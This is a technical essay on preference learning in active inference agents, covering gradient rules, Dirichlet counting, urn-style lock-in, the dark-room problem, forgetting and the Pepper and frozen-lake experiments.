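Only the last sum contains c, so the gradient of risk with respect to c is p − q. An agent that descends this gradient uses its own forecast as the target for its preferences.

The policy of staying in the cold room, with the forecast (0.1, 0.9), gives the gradient (0.7, −0.7). One step of size 0.5 lowers the preference for warmth from 0.80 to about 0.67, and the risk of staying falls from 1.15 to 0.70 nats, although the room is no warmer. After three steps the preference for warmth is 0.42, so the agent now prefers the cold, and the risk has fallen to 0.26. The risk reaches zero when the agent's preferences match the forecast.

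The change also affects behaviour. After the first step, the probability of leaving drops from 0.75 to 0.67, since cold has become less objectionable.

The preference still falls if the agent applies the update to its better policy, moving. The forecast for moving is (0.7, 0.3), so the gradient for warmth is 0.1 and descent lowers the preference to 0.7. Every available policy lowers it, because none is forecast to give 80 percent "warm" readings. If the agent averages the gradient over its policies, the preference ends up somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7, the lowest and highest forecasts. Under this rule, the agent loses a preference that no current policy can satisfy, even if that preference would have led it to look for a better policy or to value one that turned up, like the heater.

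The two rules so far have the same resting points if the agent's forecasts are accurate. When they aren't, lowering risk is worse because the forecast q comes entirely from A and B. Fitting uses readings that have occurred, so mistakes in A and B don't affect it. If the agent wrongly believes that every other room is cold too, lowering risk can teach it to prefer the cold without it ever opening a door. If it has no idea what is next door and forecasts (0.5, 0.5), lowering the risk of moving makes it indifferent to temperature.

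If the agent can choose both its policy and its preferences, it can bring the risk of any policy to zero, leaving G equal to ambiguity minus the information it expects to gain. In the cold room, both policies then score 0.325, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. If there is also a closet where the sensor always reads "cold", the closet scores zero once the agent has nothing more to learn there, and it beats both rooms. This is the dark closet of the old objection, and an agent that adjusts its preferences to lower its risk no longer has any preference that would keep it out.

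### Is expected free energy a legitimate objective for preferences?

Da Costa and colleagues define G as a function that scores each policy, or course of action, against the agent's preferences. If the agent changes its policy and G falls, it expects to come closer to meeting those preferences. But if it changes the preferences themselves, the scores before and after aren't comparable, because they are measured against different standards.

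The usual defence of learning by free energy doesn't apply to learning c from G. When an agent adjusts A to lower F, it compares explanations of the same readings. F can never go below the surprise of those readings, and an A that explains them badly raises that surprise. G depends on outcomes the agent imagines rather than on fixed readings, so no reading can count against a change in c.

Champion and colleagues draw a similar division from the mathematics. They acknowledge that older work proposed a correspondence between F and G, but say that the field now recognises them as "very different". They describe one case where the two are cleanly linked, in systems with practically no random fluctuations, where sensing carries almost no uncertainty, which rules out a sensor that errs one time in ten.

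There is a serious counterargument. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that planning by G can be a case of minimising F after all, given a suitably enlarged model. They multiply the generative model by a factor for the preferences and by three further factors that they call epistemic priors. These favour plans that could lead to a variety of states, states that produce clear observations, and observations that are informative about the model's parameters. The F of the enlarged model then splits into

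F = E_Q[G] + complexity + constant

where complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs about the future depart from the original model. In this version the preferences are one more prior inside a free energy, and statisticians often tune priors by descending a free energy.

Nuijten and colleagues keep the preferences fixed and minimise F only over beliefs. If someone instead held the beliefs fixed and descended their F over c, the gradient would be p − E_Q[q], the gradient of risk averaged over plans, because the complexity term doesn't contain the preferences. Descending the enlarged model's F would therefore again move the preferences toward what the agent expects. Their preferences run over hidden states, so q here is a forecast of states. In the cold room, with readings in place of states, one step of 0.5 lowers the preference for warmth from 0.80 to 0.76.

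The formal result holds, but an update to c would have no observations to learn from. As Nuijten and colleagues explain, every variable in their planning model lies in the future, so the agent has observed none of them. Tuning a prior makes sense when there are data for it to explain. Here the agent would tune its preferences to forecasts that come from its own model and its own intended actions. Nuijten and colleagues also warn of what they call optimistic inference. If a planner treats the goal as something that has already happened, its beliefs can shift towards lucky outcomes. A forecast with this bias is closer to the preferences than the true prospects are, so p − q no longer reliably measures how far the agent will fall short.

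*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) builds on the same construction for agents that are given their preferences but have to learn both A and B. Waldeck notes that G contains the agent's own conditional beliefs inside the logarithm, so it is not a variational free energy against any fixed model. The agent therefore rebuilds the model each time it plans. It plans with frozen copies of its beliefs about A and B, so that only real observations can change those beliefs, not imagined ones. In two simulated grid worlds, this agent learned both matrices and reached its goal in every episode, whereas simpler planners stopped learning early or took a risky route.

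If imagined observations shouldn't change beliefs, it is hard to see why they should change preferences, as they do when the agent lowers risk by adjusting c. The rule also has a stopping point only because the logits in c pass through a softmax, which makes the preferences add up to one. If the agent adjusted raw rewards instead, the gradient would be −q rather than p − q. Descent would then keep raising the reward for every outcome in proportion to how much the agent expects it, and risk would fall without limit.

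Part of the disagreement is about what a preference is. Da Costa and colleagues hold that the generative model specifies the preferred states, and that the agent's model evolves to fit its observations. Preferences could then be learned unless something prevented it, as infinite precision does for the innate ones. Champion and colleagues treat preferences as a separate target, so arguments about fitting a model don't apply to them.

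An exemption can also be partial. Let p₀ be the designer's preferences and add to the risk a penalty of λ D_KL[p₀ ‖ p], whose gradient is λ(p − p₀). The resting point becomes

p = (q + λ p₀) / (1 + λ)

For the policy of staying, λ = 1 leaves a preference for warmth of 0.45, and λ = 9 leaves 0.73. In the limit of infinite λ, which is the infinitely precise case, the preference stays at 0.8. The penalty protects the original preferences but doesn't supply a reason to move away from them. The case against treating G as an objective for preferences looks stronger than the case for it. The gradient is computable and following it reliably lowers G, but a lower G no longer means that the agent is better off by any standard it held before.

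### Inferring preferences from conduct

Torresan and colleagues write the standard F as a sum of divergences for A, B and the policies, plus a term that measures how well each policy explains the past. Only the divergence of the inferred policies Q(π) from their prior P(π) depends on the preferences, through two terms, γ E_Q[G] and ln Z. The update to precision came from this same divergence.

The gradient of G(π) with respect to c is p − q_π, where q_π is the forecast under that policy, because ambiguity and information gain don't depend on the preferences. So γ E_Q[G] contributes γ E_Q[p − q], and ln Z contributes −γ E_P[p − q]. The two p's cancel. Descent therefore changes c in the direction

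γ ( E_Q[q] − E_P[q] )

This has the same form as the update to precision, with forecasts in place of scores. E_P[q] is the average forecast if the agent acts on its preferences, and E_Q[q] is the average forecast given what it infers it is doing. When the agent finds itself pursuing more warmth than its preferences would predict, it concludes from its behavior, as an onlooker would, that it must want warmth more.

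In the cold room at γ = 1, E_P[q] gives "warm" readings a probability of 0.55. If the agent finds itself walking next door and is 95 percent sure it is moving, E_Q[q] gives them a probability of 0.67. One step of size 0.5 then raises the agent's preference for warmth from 0.80 to 0.82.

Suppose the door is jammed. The agent tries to leave but recognises the room it started in. Its model doesn't allow for jammed doors. Under B, moving always takes the agent out of the room, so it can explain still being there only by inferring that it has been following the policy of staying. It becomes 95 percent sure of this, and E_Q[q] gives "warm" readings a probability of only 0.13. The same step now lowers its preference for warmth from 0.80 to 0.72. If this happens four times, with equally strong evidence each time and nothing else in the model changing, the preference falls to 0.46, and the agent prefers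 to stay even though it tried to leave every time.

Each inference is sound given the model, but B is wrong, and the error ends up in the preferences because the agent is free to change them. If the agent had fitted its preferences to experience, its preference for warmth would have settled at 0.1, the true share of "warm" readings. Here, as long as the door stays jammed, the evidence always makes staying more probable than the agent expected, so the preference keeps falling towards zero in ever smaller steps. For the agent to find it unsurprising to stay 95 percent of the time, the preference would have to be below 0.005, because it also has to account for the agent's apparent lack of curiosity about the room next door.

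Many agents, such as Torresan and colleagues' maze agents, have no access to the actions they have already taken and must infer their policy from what they observe. If the agent does keep a record of pushing the door, Q puts all its weight on moving. The gradient step then correctly raises the preference for warmth slightly, to 0.82, even though the agent is still in the cold.

But a reliable record removes most of the reason for using this rule. If the agent draws its policies at random from P and always knows which one it drew, E_Q[q] equals E_P[q] on average, so the expected step is zero and the preferences drift randomly. If it instead always takes the most probable action, as Torresan and colleagues' agents do, it will move every time, even though its model gives moving a probability of only 0.75. Each trial then counts as further evidence that the agent prefers warmth, and the preference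 grows without any new information about whether warmth is good.

Changes to several of the agent's parameters could also explain the jammed door. The agent could lower its precision γ and conclude that it chooses carelessly, or correct B and conclude that moving sometimes fails. The second conclusion is right, but the agent weights each transition by the probability of the policy that led to it. If it is 95 percent sure that it was staying, it adds only a twentieth of a count to "moving leaves me in the cold". Its mistaken belief that it stayed therefore makes it slow to correct what it believes about the door. Most of the adjustment goes to the preferences and γ instead. As γ falls, the preferences also change more slowly, since the step is proportional to γ.

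A further complication is that the prior over policies in active inference changes with each new outcome, which Sajid and colleagues consider rare in Bayesian schemes. The agent recomputes G as its beliefs change, so E_P[q] moves between steps. A preference that was consistent with the agent's conduct may later be inconsistent with it, even though neither has changed.

In many agents none of this can happen, because the relevant term is missing. Mazzaglia and colleagues explain that people who minimise F on past data generally leave out the divergence over policies, because past policies are known. The remaining terms don't contain the preferences, so their gradient with respect to c is zero. The bound that trains a neural-network agent's encoder, decoder and transition network has this form, so a programmer who makes the preferences trainable and descends that bound will not change them.

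### Learning from a loss set outside the agent

In all the updates so far, the target is something the agent has experienced, forecast or inferred about itself. A loss from outside can bring in a target that the agent would never have come across alone. Demonstrations are the obvious example. Suppose a person who is in the same cold room, with the same two options, chooses a policy π, and the agent adjusts its preferences to make that choice probable. The loss is −ln P(π), and its gradient, averaged over many demonstrations D, is

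γ ( E_P[q] − E_D[q] )

This is the gradient of F from the jammed-door example, with the demonstrated policies replacing the agent's inferred ones. The agent now explains the demonstrator's behavior rather than its own, so its own jammed door no longer affects its preferences.

If the person leaves the room nine times in ten and the agent assumes their precision γ is 1, descent settles on a preference for warmth of 0.96. If the agent assumes γ is 4, the same demonstrations yield only 0.61. Behaviour alone doesn't determine both the preference and the precision. The agent also has to assume that the person shares its knowledge and values information as much as it does. If a jammed door kept the person in the room, the agent will wrongly infer that they like the cold.

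A simpler method is to copy the person's outcomes. If d is the frequencies of their readings, the loss −Σ d ln p has the gradient p − d, so descent stops at p = d. This needs no assumption about γ, but it is only the fitting rule applied to someone else's experience. The agent therefore learns what people get, which may differ from what they want. For example, someone who can't quite afford their heating will have colder readings than they would like.

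Demonstrations aren't the only possibility. Suppose a rater assigns each policy a loss ℓ(π), and the agent minimises the average loss over the policies that it would choose. The gradient is

γ Σ P(π) ℓ(π) ( q_π − E_P[q] )

which is γ times the covariance between the loss and the forecast. If staying costs 1 and moving costs 0, the first step of size 0.5 raises the preference for warmth from 0.80 to 0.82. It then keeps rising towards 1, because any chance of staying still costs something. The rater only wanted the agent to leave a cold room, and the agent has learned to care about nothing except "warm" readings. A penalty for moving away from p₀ would halt this, as it would for the other rules.

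Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) are among those who use an outside target. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, they interpret G as a negative value function and learn the preferences from experts. An outside target doesn't guarantee good preferences, because the target or the agent's model of the people who supply it can be wrong. But only an outside target can correct a preference when the agent's experience, forecasts and conduct are all cold and agree with each other.

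| Objective | Gradient with respect to c | Where descent stops | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise of past readings under the preferences, −ln p(o) | p − o | At the frequencies the agent experiences | The agent comes to want whatever it usually gets |
| Risk of a policy | p − q | Where the agent wants what it expects | Risk disappears with no change in the world, and mistaken forecasts become preferences |
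| Standard F, through the prior over policies | γ(E_P[q] − E_Q[q]) | Where the agent's inferred conduct matches what its preferences predict | An obstacle missing from the model looks like a lack of desire |
| Loss from outside, such as −ln P(π) for demonstrated policies | γ(E_P[q] − E_D[q]) | Where the agent's policies promise the same outcomes as the demonstrated ones | Errors in the demonstrations, or in the agent's model of the demonstrator, become preferences |

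## What does an agent come to prefer when it learns only from its own experience?

In a 2019 experiment, Sajid and colleagues removed an active inference agent's preferences and let it form new ones by counting the outcomes it experienced. The agent came to seek a prize in some runs and a hole in the ice in others.

### The frozen lake

The setting is a small version of FrozenLake, a standard practice problem in reinforcement learning, with a grid of nine squares numbered row by row. The agent starts on square 1 and can make up to 15 moves. One of squares 6 and 8 has a Frisbee and the other has a hole, and the agent can't leave either square once it enters. It observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere.

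In the ordinary version of the task, the designers set the preferences at 4 nats for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, which makes the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole under the preference distribution. With the Frisbee in a fixed place, an agent with these preferences averaged 99.9 points out of 100. An agent with fixed, flat preferences averaged 50.0. Finding either the hole or the Frisbee reveals the Frisbee's location equally well, so this agent went to each about half the time.

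For the learning experiment, Sajid and colleagues stored the preferences as Dirichlet counts, starting at 1 for every outcome. They did the same for A, with starting counts of 5. Then they switched on learning in stages.

First the agent learned only A and had no preferences. In 15 simulations it explored efficiently. Its first route ran through squares 1, 2, 3 and 6 without revisiting any, and it kept trying new routes over the next four episodes.

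Next the agent learned its preferences but not A. The researchers simulated this 10 times and describe two kinds of result. In one, the agent came across the hole first and couldn't leave. It kept observing the negative score, so the counts for that score grew and the agent came to prefer it. Nothing counteracted this, because "negative" was only a label until the agent had a preference about it. Sajid and colleagues express this agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes." In the other, the agent kept ending up at the Frisbee and learned to prefer that.

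Finally the agent learned both, again in 10 simulations. Uncertainty about the two sets of counts made every square worth a visit, so it explored at first. After five trials, it went straight to the hole. (The account of this stage is inconsistent. Sajid and colleagues first describe an agent that hides in holes, and then, apparently about the same results, one that prefers the goal.)

The agent kept separate counts for each time step, so it also learned to prefer neutral scores for the first three steps and the hole or the Frisbee from the fourth. This timing only reflects how long the walk takes, but the agent had no way to distinguish what was good about its experience from facts about the grid.

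Sajid and colleagues present their simulations only as an illustration of the concepts. They don't report how many runs ended with each preference, or whether "10 times" means ten agents or ten episodes of one agent. The experiment therefore shows that counting can produce either preference, but not how often each occurs.

They also don't regard the hole-seeker as a failure. On their definition, an active inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. They argue that achievable outcomes make suitable preferences because those are the outcomes that keep an agent viable in its environment. But falling into a hole is achievable, and this agent remains viable only because the program puts it back on square 1 after every fall. An animal that fell through real ice would not survive long enough to accumulate the counts needed to prefer it. Sajid and colleagues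 do concede that such hidden motives are clearly undesirable if the aim is to solve a problem that someone else has specified.

Research on learned preferences has grown slowly since then. Sajid and others published a follow-up in 2021 on an agent called Pepper. A 2022 survey by Mazzaglia and colleagues mentions that preferences over states can be learned from past experience, using conjugate priors such as Dirichlet counts, or from expert demonstrations. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues judged that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do. The only exceptions they cited were the Pepper study and Shin, Kim and Hwang's work on learning from experts. They leave preferences learned with Dirichlet counts to future research.

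The frozen-lake agents don't really contradict that judgement. They did learn preferences, but those preferences were a record of what they had done. The counts don't distinguish an outcome the agent ought to seek from one it reached by accident, and of the two exceptions, only the expert-taught agents have a source that could make the distinction.

### When an accident becomes permanent

A small model shows when an early accident decides what an agent will want. Give the agent two rooms, one always warm and one always cold, a sensor that never errs, and full knowledge of both. Each visit to a room gives one reading, and each reading adds one count to the agent's preferences. Let n_w and n_c be the counts for warm and cold, and N their total. There is no ambiguity and nothing left to learn, so the expected free energy of going to the warm room is just its risk, −ln(n_w/N). The softmax turns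 this into

P(warm) = n_w^γ / (n_w^γ + n_c^γ)

since N cancels. The policy precision γ has become an exponent on the counts.

Probability theorists call this process an urn with feedback. The original version is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour, which corresponds to γ = 1. The economist Brian Arthur used the general version to model competing technologies, where each sale of a technology makes further sales of it more likely. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, work out the urn's long-run behaviour for a wide range of feedback rules.

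If the agent starts with one count for each room and γ = 1, the probability of any particular sequence of k warm visits and n − k cold ones is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever their order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of k warm visits in total is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After ten visits, the agent is as likely to have gone to the warm room every time as exactly five times. In the long run, its preference for warmth settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two identical agents in identical buildings could end up at 0.9 and 0.15 by chance.

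When γ is above 1, one room eventually gets every visit. Gottfried and Grosskinsky call this strong monopoly, and it is easier to explain if the process is treated as a race. Each room collects counts on its own clock, and a room with k counts takes an average time of 1/k^γ to get the next one. The order in which the counts arrive has exactly the same probabilities as in the urn. If γ is greater than 1, the waiting times add up to a finite total, so a room can collect infinitely many counts in a finite time. One room gets there first, and the other gets no more visits after that. If γ is 1 or less, the total is infinite and both rooms keep getting visits forever.

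The lock-in can be immediate. With γ at 2 and one count each, 54 percent of agents choose the same room on every visit; with γ at 4, 92 percent do. An agent that always takes the most probable action, as Torresan and colleagues' maze agents do, would lock on after its first visit. All of these agents have a firm preference between warm and cold, though most have only experienced one of the two.

When γ is below 1, a lead gradually erodes and the preference returns to 0.5 from any starting point, which also erases whatever preference the designer wrote. The table compares an agent that starts with no preference to one that starts with counts of 8 and 2, which give the earlier preference of 0.8 for warmth.

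| Precision γ | Long-run preference for warmth, starting from (1, 1) | Starting from (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, passing through about 0.60 after 90 visits and 0.53 after 1,000 |
| 1 | Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | Random: 0.8 on average, below 0.5 for 2 agents in 100 |
| 2 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1, except for about 1 agent in 5,000 that ends at 0 |

In the bottom right case, the agent almost always keeps the direction of its original preference but not the strength. It was supposed to like warmth four times as much as cold, but it ends up liking only warmth. Larger starting counts don't prevent this. With starting counts of 800 and 200, the preference for warmth stays very close to 0.8 when γ is 1, but still climbs to 1 when γ is 2.

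Small leads matter more as counts accumulate. By a theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review, an agent with counts of 55 and 45 and a γ of 2 has about a 96 percent probability of eventually choosing only the warm room, although its preference is still close to even. The time this takes varies widely because the number of visits to the losing room has a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few agents will look undecided for a very long time. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) describes late monopolies, in which the eventual loser wins most of the early steps before the winner suddenly takes over. These can occur when one option also has much stronger feedback than the other. The two rooms here have equal feedback, but in either case an agent's early choices may reveal little about what it will finally want.

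Lock-in in the frozen lake doesn't require unusually high precision. An agent sums expected free energy over all the steps of a policy, and once it falls into the hole it stays there. If its policies look ahead to three steps in the hole, the hole's count enters the sum three times, so the ratio of counts is raised to the power 3γ. Suppose the precision γ is 1 and the agent has fallen in five times, so the hole has six counts at each of those steps and the Frisbee still has one. The agent then favours the hole over the Frisbee by 6³, or 216 to 1. That would account for an agent that goes straight to the hole after five trials.

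The urn model leaves out curiosity, which would occasionally send the agent to the neglected room while it still had something to learn there. It also lets the agent have whichever outcome it chooses. In the cold-room example, moving gave "warm" readings only 70 percent of the time, which limited how strong the agent's preferences could become, so a γ of 2 needn't cause complete lock-in there.

### The dark room

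If an agent learns to like wherever it has been, the old objection known as the dark-room problem arises again.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question through a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton points out that surprise depends on how an agent assigns probabilities, and he sees two possibilities. If the agent may interpret the world however it likes, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, so the theory that agents minimise surprise is true by definition. If the probabilities are simply the frequencies with which the agent has received its data, the theory is no longer true by definition, but it implies that the agent should go to the nearest dark room and never move again.

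He illustrates the first possibility with robots that film football matches. They all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot does nothing, because blobs are normal by the statistics of the image itself. Another assigns low probability to untextured patches of colour, so it wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.

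Friston answers, in Friston, Thornton and Clark, that surprise is always relative to a model, which evolution has shaped. A dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that has evolved or developed to live in one, as some cave animals have. A creature that predicts a rich, stimulating environment will leave at the first opportunity. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the same answer in terms of prior preferences, since humans don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might.

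If the cold-room agent's preferences are fixed at 0.8 for warmth and 0.2 for cold, a warm reading always scores 0.22 nats of surprise under them and a cold one 1.61. Suppose the agent instead learns its preferences by counting readings, starting from 8 warm and 2 cold. After it has been locked in the cold for 90 readings, its preference for cold is 0.92, and a cold reading scores 0.08 nats, less than a warm one did at the start. If someone then unlocks the door, the agent has no reason based on temperature to leave.

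This is Thornton's second possibility, since the agent's preferences are now the frequencies of its own data plus a few starting counts. His conclusion needs one correction, because the agent returns to the most familiar environment, which isn't necessarily the least stimulating. For example, an agent that has spent its life in a busy room may well stay there.

Dark rooms do have an advantage over noisy ones. Suppose the warm room becomes a noisy one, where the sensor reads "red" or "blue" at random, and the cold room becomes a dark one, where the reading is always the same. The random readings have an ambiguity of ln 2, which makes the agent less likely to choose the noisy room. If that room has n counts, divided equally between red and blue, its weight in the agent's choice is (n/2)^γ, while a dark room with n counts has a weight of n^γ. With γ at 1, visits to the noisy room grow only as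 the square root of visits to the dark one. An agent that starts with 90 counts for the noisy room and 10 for the dark one will, on the average path, have equal counts after about 1,500 visits, and the dark room's lead will grow from then on.

If the colours instead reveal something about a hidden state, such as the weather outside, the penalty disappears and neither room is at a disadvantage. So an agent that learns its preferences may keep its taste for variety as long as it is informative.

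Friston's appeal to evolution doesn't carry over easily to learned preferences, since nothing selects against a simulated agent that restarts after every fall. In the dialogue, Clark asks what determines the niche and timescale for judging an agent. Friston replies that the agent's job is to keep free energy low over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". By that standard, an agent that has learned to expect the dark does very well. Friston also says that because an agent's priors are part of its model, they are updated to minimise free energy. This is what happens to the agent locked in the cold.

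Sun and Firestone reopened the debate in 2020 by asking why an agent that minimises prediction error should do anything other than sit idle in a predictable room. Two replies to them are relevant to learned preferences.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises expected free energy will explore, and that this curiosity will lead it out of dark rooms. This should work when the agent doesn't know the room's surroundings. But its curiosity about A and B fades as it learns them, while the counts in its preferences keep growing. The frozen-lake agent that learned both A and its preferences had every incentive to explore, yet it gave up exploring in favour of the hole. Sajid and colleagues likewise expect an agent with flat, fixed preferences to lose its sense of purpose in an unchanging environment once it has nothing left to learn.

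The other reply was optimism, which Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarise as the idea that agents predict favourable outcomes, such as a full stomach, and act to make those predictions come true. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, explain why agents hold such predictions firmly. Some predictions about the body are innately precise. Others become precise because the agent repeats an action, as with habits, or adopts the expectations of parents and peers.

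The innate predictions behave like fixed preferences, so for them the reply is as strong as it was in 2012. It is weaker for precision gained by repetition, which is the same mechanism that locks the urn. On this account, a creature that repeatedly sits in the dark should come to predict the dark more and more firmly. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* makes a related criticism, that an agent which seeks out dark rooms would also be "optimistic" in this sense, since it too expects to end up in its characteristic states.

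The dark room problem arose in practice in a more recent agent design, *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024). The agent wanders freely before anyone gives it a task, and it derives its preferences from its own model of the world. These preferences favour transitions that the model already predicts with confidence, so under the conventional rule of minimising expected free energy, the agent would stay where everything is predictable. The researchers saw this problem and changed a scaling parameter in the agent's objective so that it selects actions likely to improve its model.

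Only the part of the 2012 reply about preferences that experience can't change still holds. A designer could fix a few preferences, as evolution seems to have done with body temperature, and let the agent learn the rest. Choosing which ones to fix is hard. In a separate frozen-lake test with fixed preferences, Sajid and colleagues gave agents a dislike of the hole and no preference for the Frisbee. The agents knew that the hole was on square 6 or square 8 but not which, so they avoided both squares and wandered until their 15 moves ran out.

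## How do learned preferences follow a changing environment?

An agent that learns its preferences by counting observations changes them slowly. Suppose it starts with one count each for "warm" and "cold", and its first 50 readings are all "warm", which brings the counts to 51 and 1. If the heating then fails and every later reading is "cold", the agent needs 50 cold readings to become indifferent. After 500 warm readings, it would need 500 cold ones. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) describes this entrenchment as a general problem with Dirichlet counts and mentions forgetting as a remedy.

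The simplest way is to shrink the old counts a little before adding each new reading:

counts ← (1 − f) × counts + new reading

At a forgetting rate f of 0.1, the counts cannot total more than 10, so 50 warm readings leave a count of 9.95 for "warm" and almost nothing for "cold". After about seven cold readings, the agent is indifferent between the two. It would still take about seven if the agent had first seen 500 warm readings.

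But seven cold readings in a row could also happen by chance. Suppose 80 percent of readings are warm and this never changes. An agent that keeps every count will settle at a preference of 0.8. If it instead forgets a tenth of its counts at each step, its preference keeps fluctuating, typically by about 0.09 in either direction, and five cold readings in a row are enough to turn a preference of 0.8 for warmth into a preference for cold. Lowering f to 0.01 reduces the fluctuation to about 0.03, but the agent then needs about 70 readings to respond to a real change.

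*Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes a learner that kept Dirichlet counts of where its actions led, and reports two failures that depended on how fast those counts decayed. When the learner retained 98 percent of its counts at each step, it couldn't learn the complex Playroom task because the counts usually decayed faster than new experience arrived. When it retained 99.99 percent, it could learn the task, but after long training it virtually ignored anything new.

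Pancham (2021), in *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments*, tested forgetting in agents crossing a grid where the wind changed direction in a repeating cycle. A constant forgetting rate made the agents slower to reach the goal. Keeping only the counts from recent trials made them faster if they could reach the goal within one trial, and otherwise made no difference. An agent can't try every action in every place during a single trial, so forgetting too much leaves large gaps in its knowledge.

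### Forgetting when surprised

A more flexible rule would forget more when something unexpected happens. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* describes a learner that estimates from experience how often its environment changes. If changes are rare, it treats a surprising event as an accident and keeps its beliefs, but if they are common, one surprise can make it discard them. *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility* suggests that brains do something similar when prediction errors trigger the release of noradrenaline, which makes the brain's model of the world more responsive to recent observations. Da Costa and colleagues propose Bayesian model reduction, which compares a learned model with simpler versions of it and can undo some of the accumulated counts.

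Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, use a rule that is easy to calculate. The share of old counts that the agent forgets is

χ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = ν / (1 − ν)

S is the surprise of the latest outcome, and ν is how changeable the agent assumes the world is. Several versions of the model were fitted to people's choices in a game where the chances of winning drifted. Versions without gradual forgetting of unchosen options fitted poorly in every dataset.

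These methods are for beliefs about the world and may not suit preferences. If the agent measures surprise by its preference distribution, the surprising outcomes are the unwanted ones. With ν at 0.1 and a preference of 0.8 for warmth, a warm reading erases 2 percent of the old counts and a cold reading erases 15 percent. If the preference for warmth is 0.98, a single cold reading erases 30 percent. Unwanted outcomes would therefore make the agent lose its strongest preferences fastest. Measuring surprise by the agent's forecasts would avoid this, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent should forget its preferences at all, since a run of cold readings is evidence that the building has become colder, not that warmth has become less worth having.

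Forgetting also gradually removes any preference the designer gave the agent. Suppose the agent starts with counts of 8 and 2. After 50 readings, these initial counts make up a sixth of the total if the agent forgets nothing, but only half a percent if it forgets a tenth of every count at each step.

Forgetting can also make lock-in worse. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a room that is always warm and one that is always cold, with a precision γ of 1 and starting counts of 8 and 2. If such agents keep every count, about 2 in 100 end up preferring the cold. If they forget a tenth of their counts at each visit, each agent's preference drifts until it reaches 0 or 1, because a neglected room keeps losing counts and so becomes even less likely to be visited. One agent in five then ends up wanting only the cold.

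### Pepper: counting preferences in a world that keeps changing

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) studied preferences learned by counting in changing environments. Their method, Pepper, extends the counting rule from the 2019 frozen-lake experiment to agents built from neural networks.

The agent first learns a generative model of its environment by minimising the variational free energy F. The researchers then freeze the networks' weights, so that any later change in behaviour comes from preferences alone. The agent then acts in episodes, choosing plans up to 15 steps long by their expected free energy. Its preference counts all start at 1, and after each episode it adds what it encountered to them, scaled by a learning rate.

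One version of Pepper learns preferences over scores, written C. The other learns them over hidden states, and Sajid and colleagues write these preferences as D, the letter that usually stands for beliefs about the starting state. In the main experiment, each hidden state is a combination of 50 variables with 64 possible values each, which the network learned to use as a summary of the agent's observations. To score a plan, the agent draws a preference distribution at random from those that its counts make plausible. With few counts, the draws differ a lot and so the agent's aims vary, but the draws become nearly identical as counts accumulate.

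#### Frozen lakes that change

The researchers used FrozenLake maps of 16 by 16 tiles, added a sub-goal tile and removed the reward signal. The map either stayed the same or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps, which they labelled 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent volatility. These labels are somewhat misleading, because the map changes ten times as often at 100 percent as at 75. They ran ten agents with different random seeds, each for 50 episodes of 50 steps.

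The study measured exploration as the Hausdorff distance between an agent's paths in different episodes. This is the largest distance from any position on one path to the nearest position on the other, so an agent that repeats its route scores close to zero.

When the map didn't change, agents with preferences over states kept to a small patch of the lake, and their counts accumulated on the same few states. Exploration was highest at 50 percent volatility, where agents took long routes away from their starting points. It fell again at 100 percent volatility, where agents had learned to prefer two locations and went straight to whichever was closer, however the map changed.

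Sajid and colleagues explain the fall as the agents learning to disregard noise. When the map changes at every step, the agent can predict very little about what it will see next from what it sees now. Their algorithm may also contribute, because it takes the counts for state preferences from the model's prediction of each state, before the agent corrects that prediction with the new image. The agent therefore learns to prefer what it expected to encounter, and under constant change its expectations may depend on little besides its own movements.

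Learned preferences don't explain all of the rise in exploration. A comparison agent that couldn't learn preferences also explored more as volatility increased, because a changing map gave it more to find out. The comparison with the unchanging map is also flawed, because agents there always started from the same place, while agents on changing maps started from a different place in each episode, which by itself makes paths differ. This flaw doesn't affect the fall between 50 and 100 percent, since starting places varied in both conditions.

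Preferences over scores hardly changed with volatility. There were only four kinds of score and most of the map was neutral, so the agents quickly came to prefer neutral tiles in every condition, though some preferred sub-goals more. Sajid and colleagues conclude that preferences need a rich set of categories to produce distinct behaviour.

The experiment shows that steady change can keep preferences uncertain and that extreme change can make them firm again. It doesn't show how quickly preferences follow a change, because each agent faced one level of volatility throughout and none learned preferences in one stable world before moving to another.

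#### Agents that look at walls

The second environment, TileWorld, is a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. The agent sees the room as a 32-by-32-pixel image and receives a number that depends on the colour of the tile it stands on. In the changing version, the floor switched between its original layout and a random one every ten steps. Three agents trained for 50 episodes of 200 steps.

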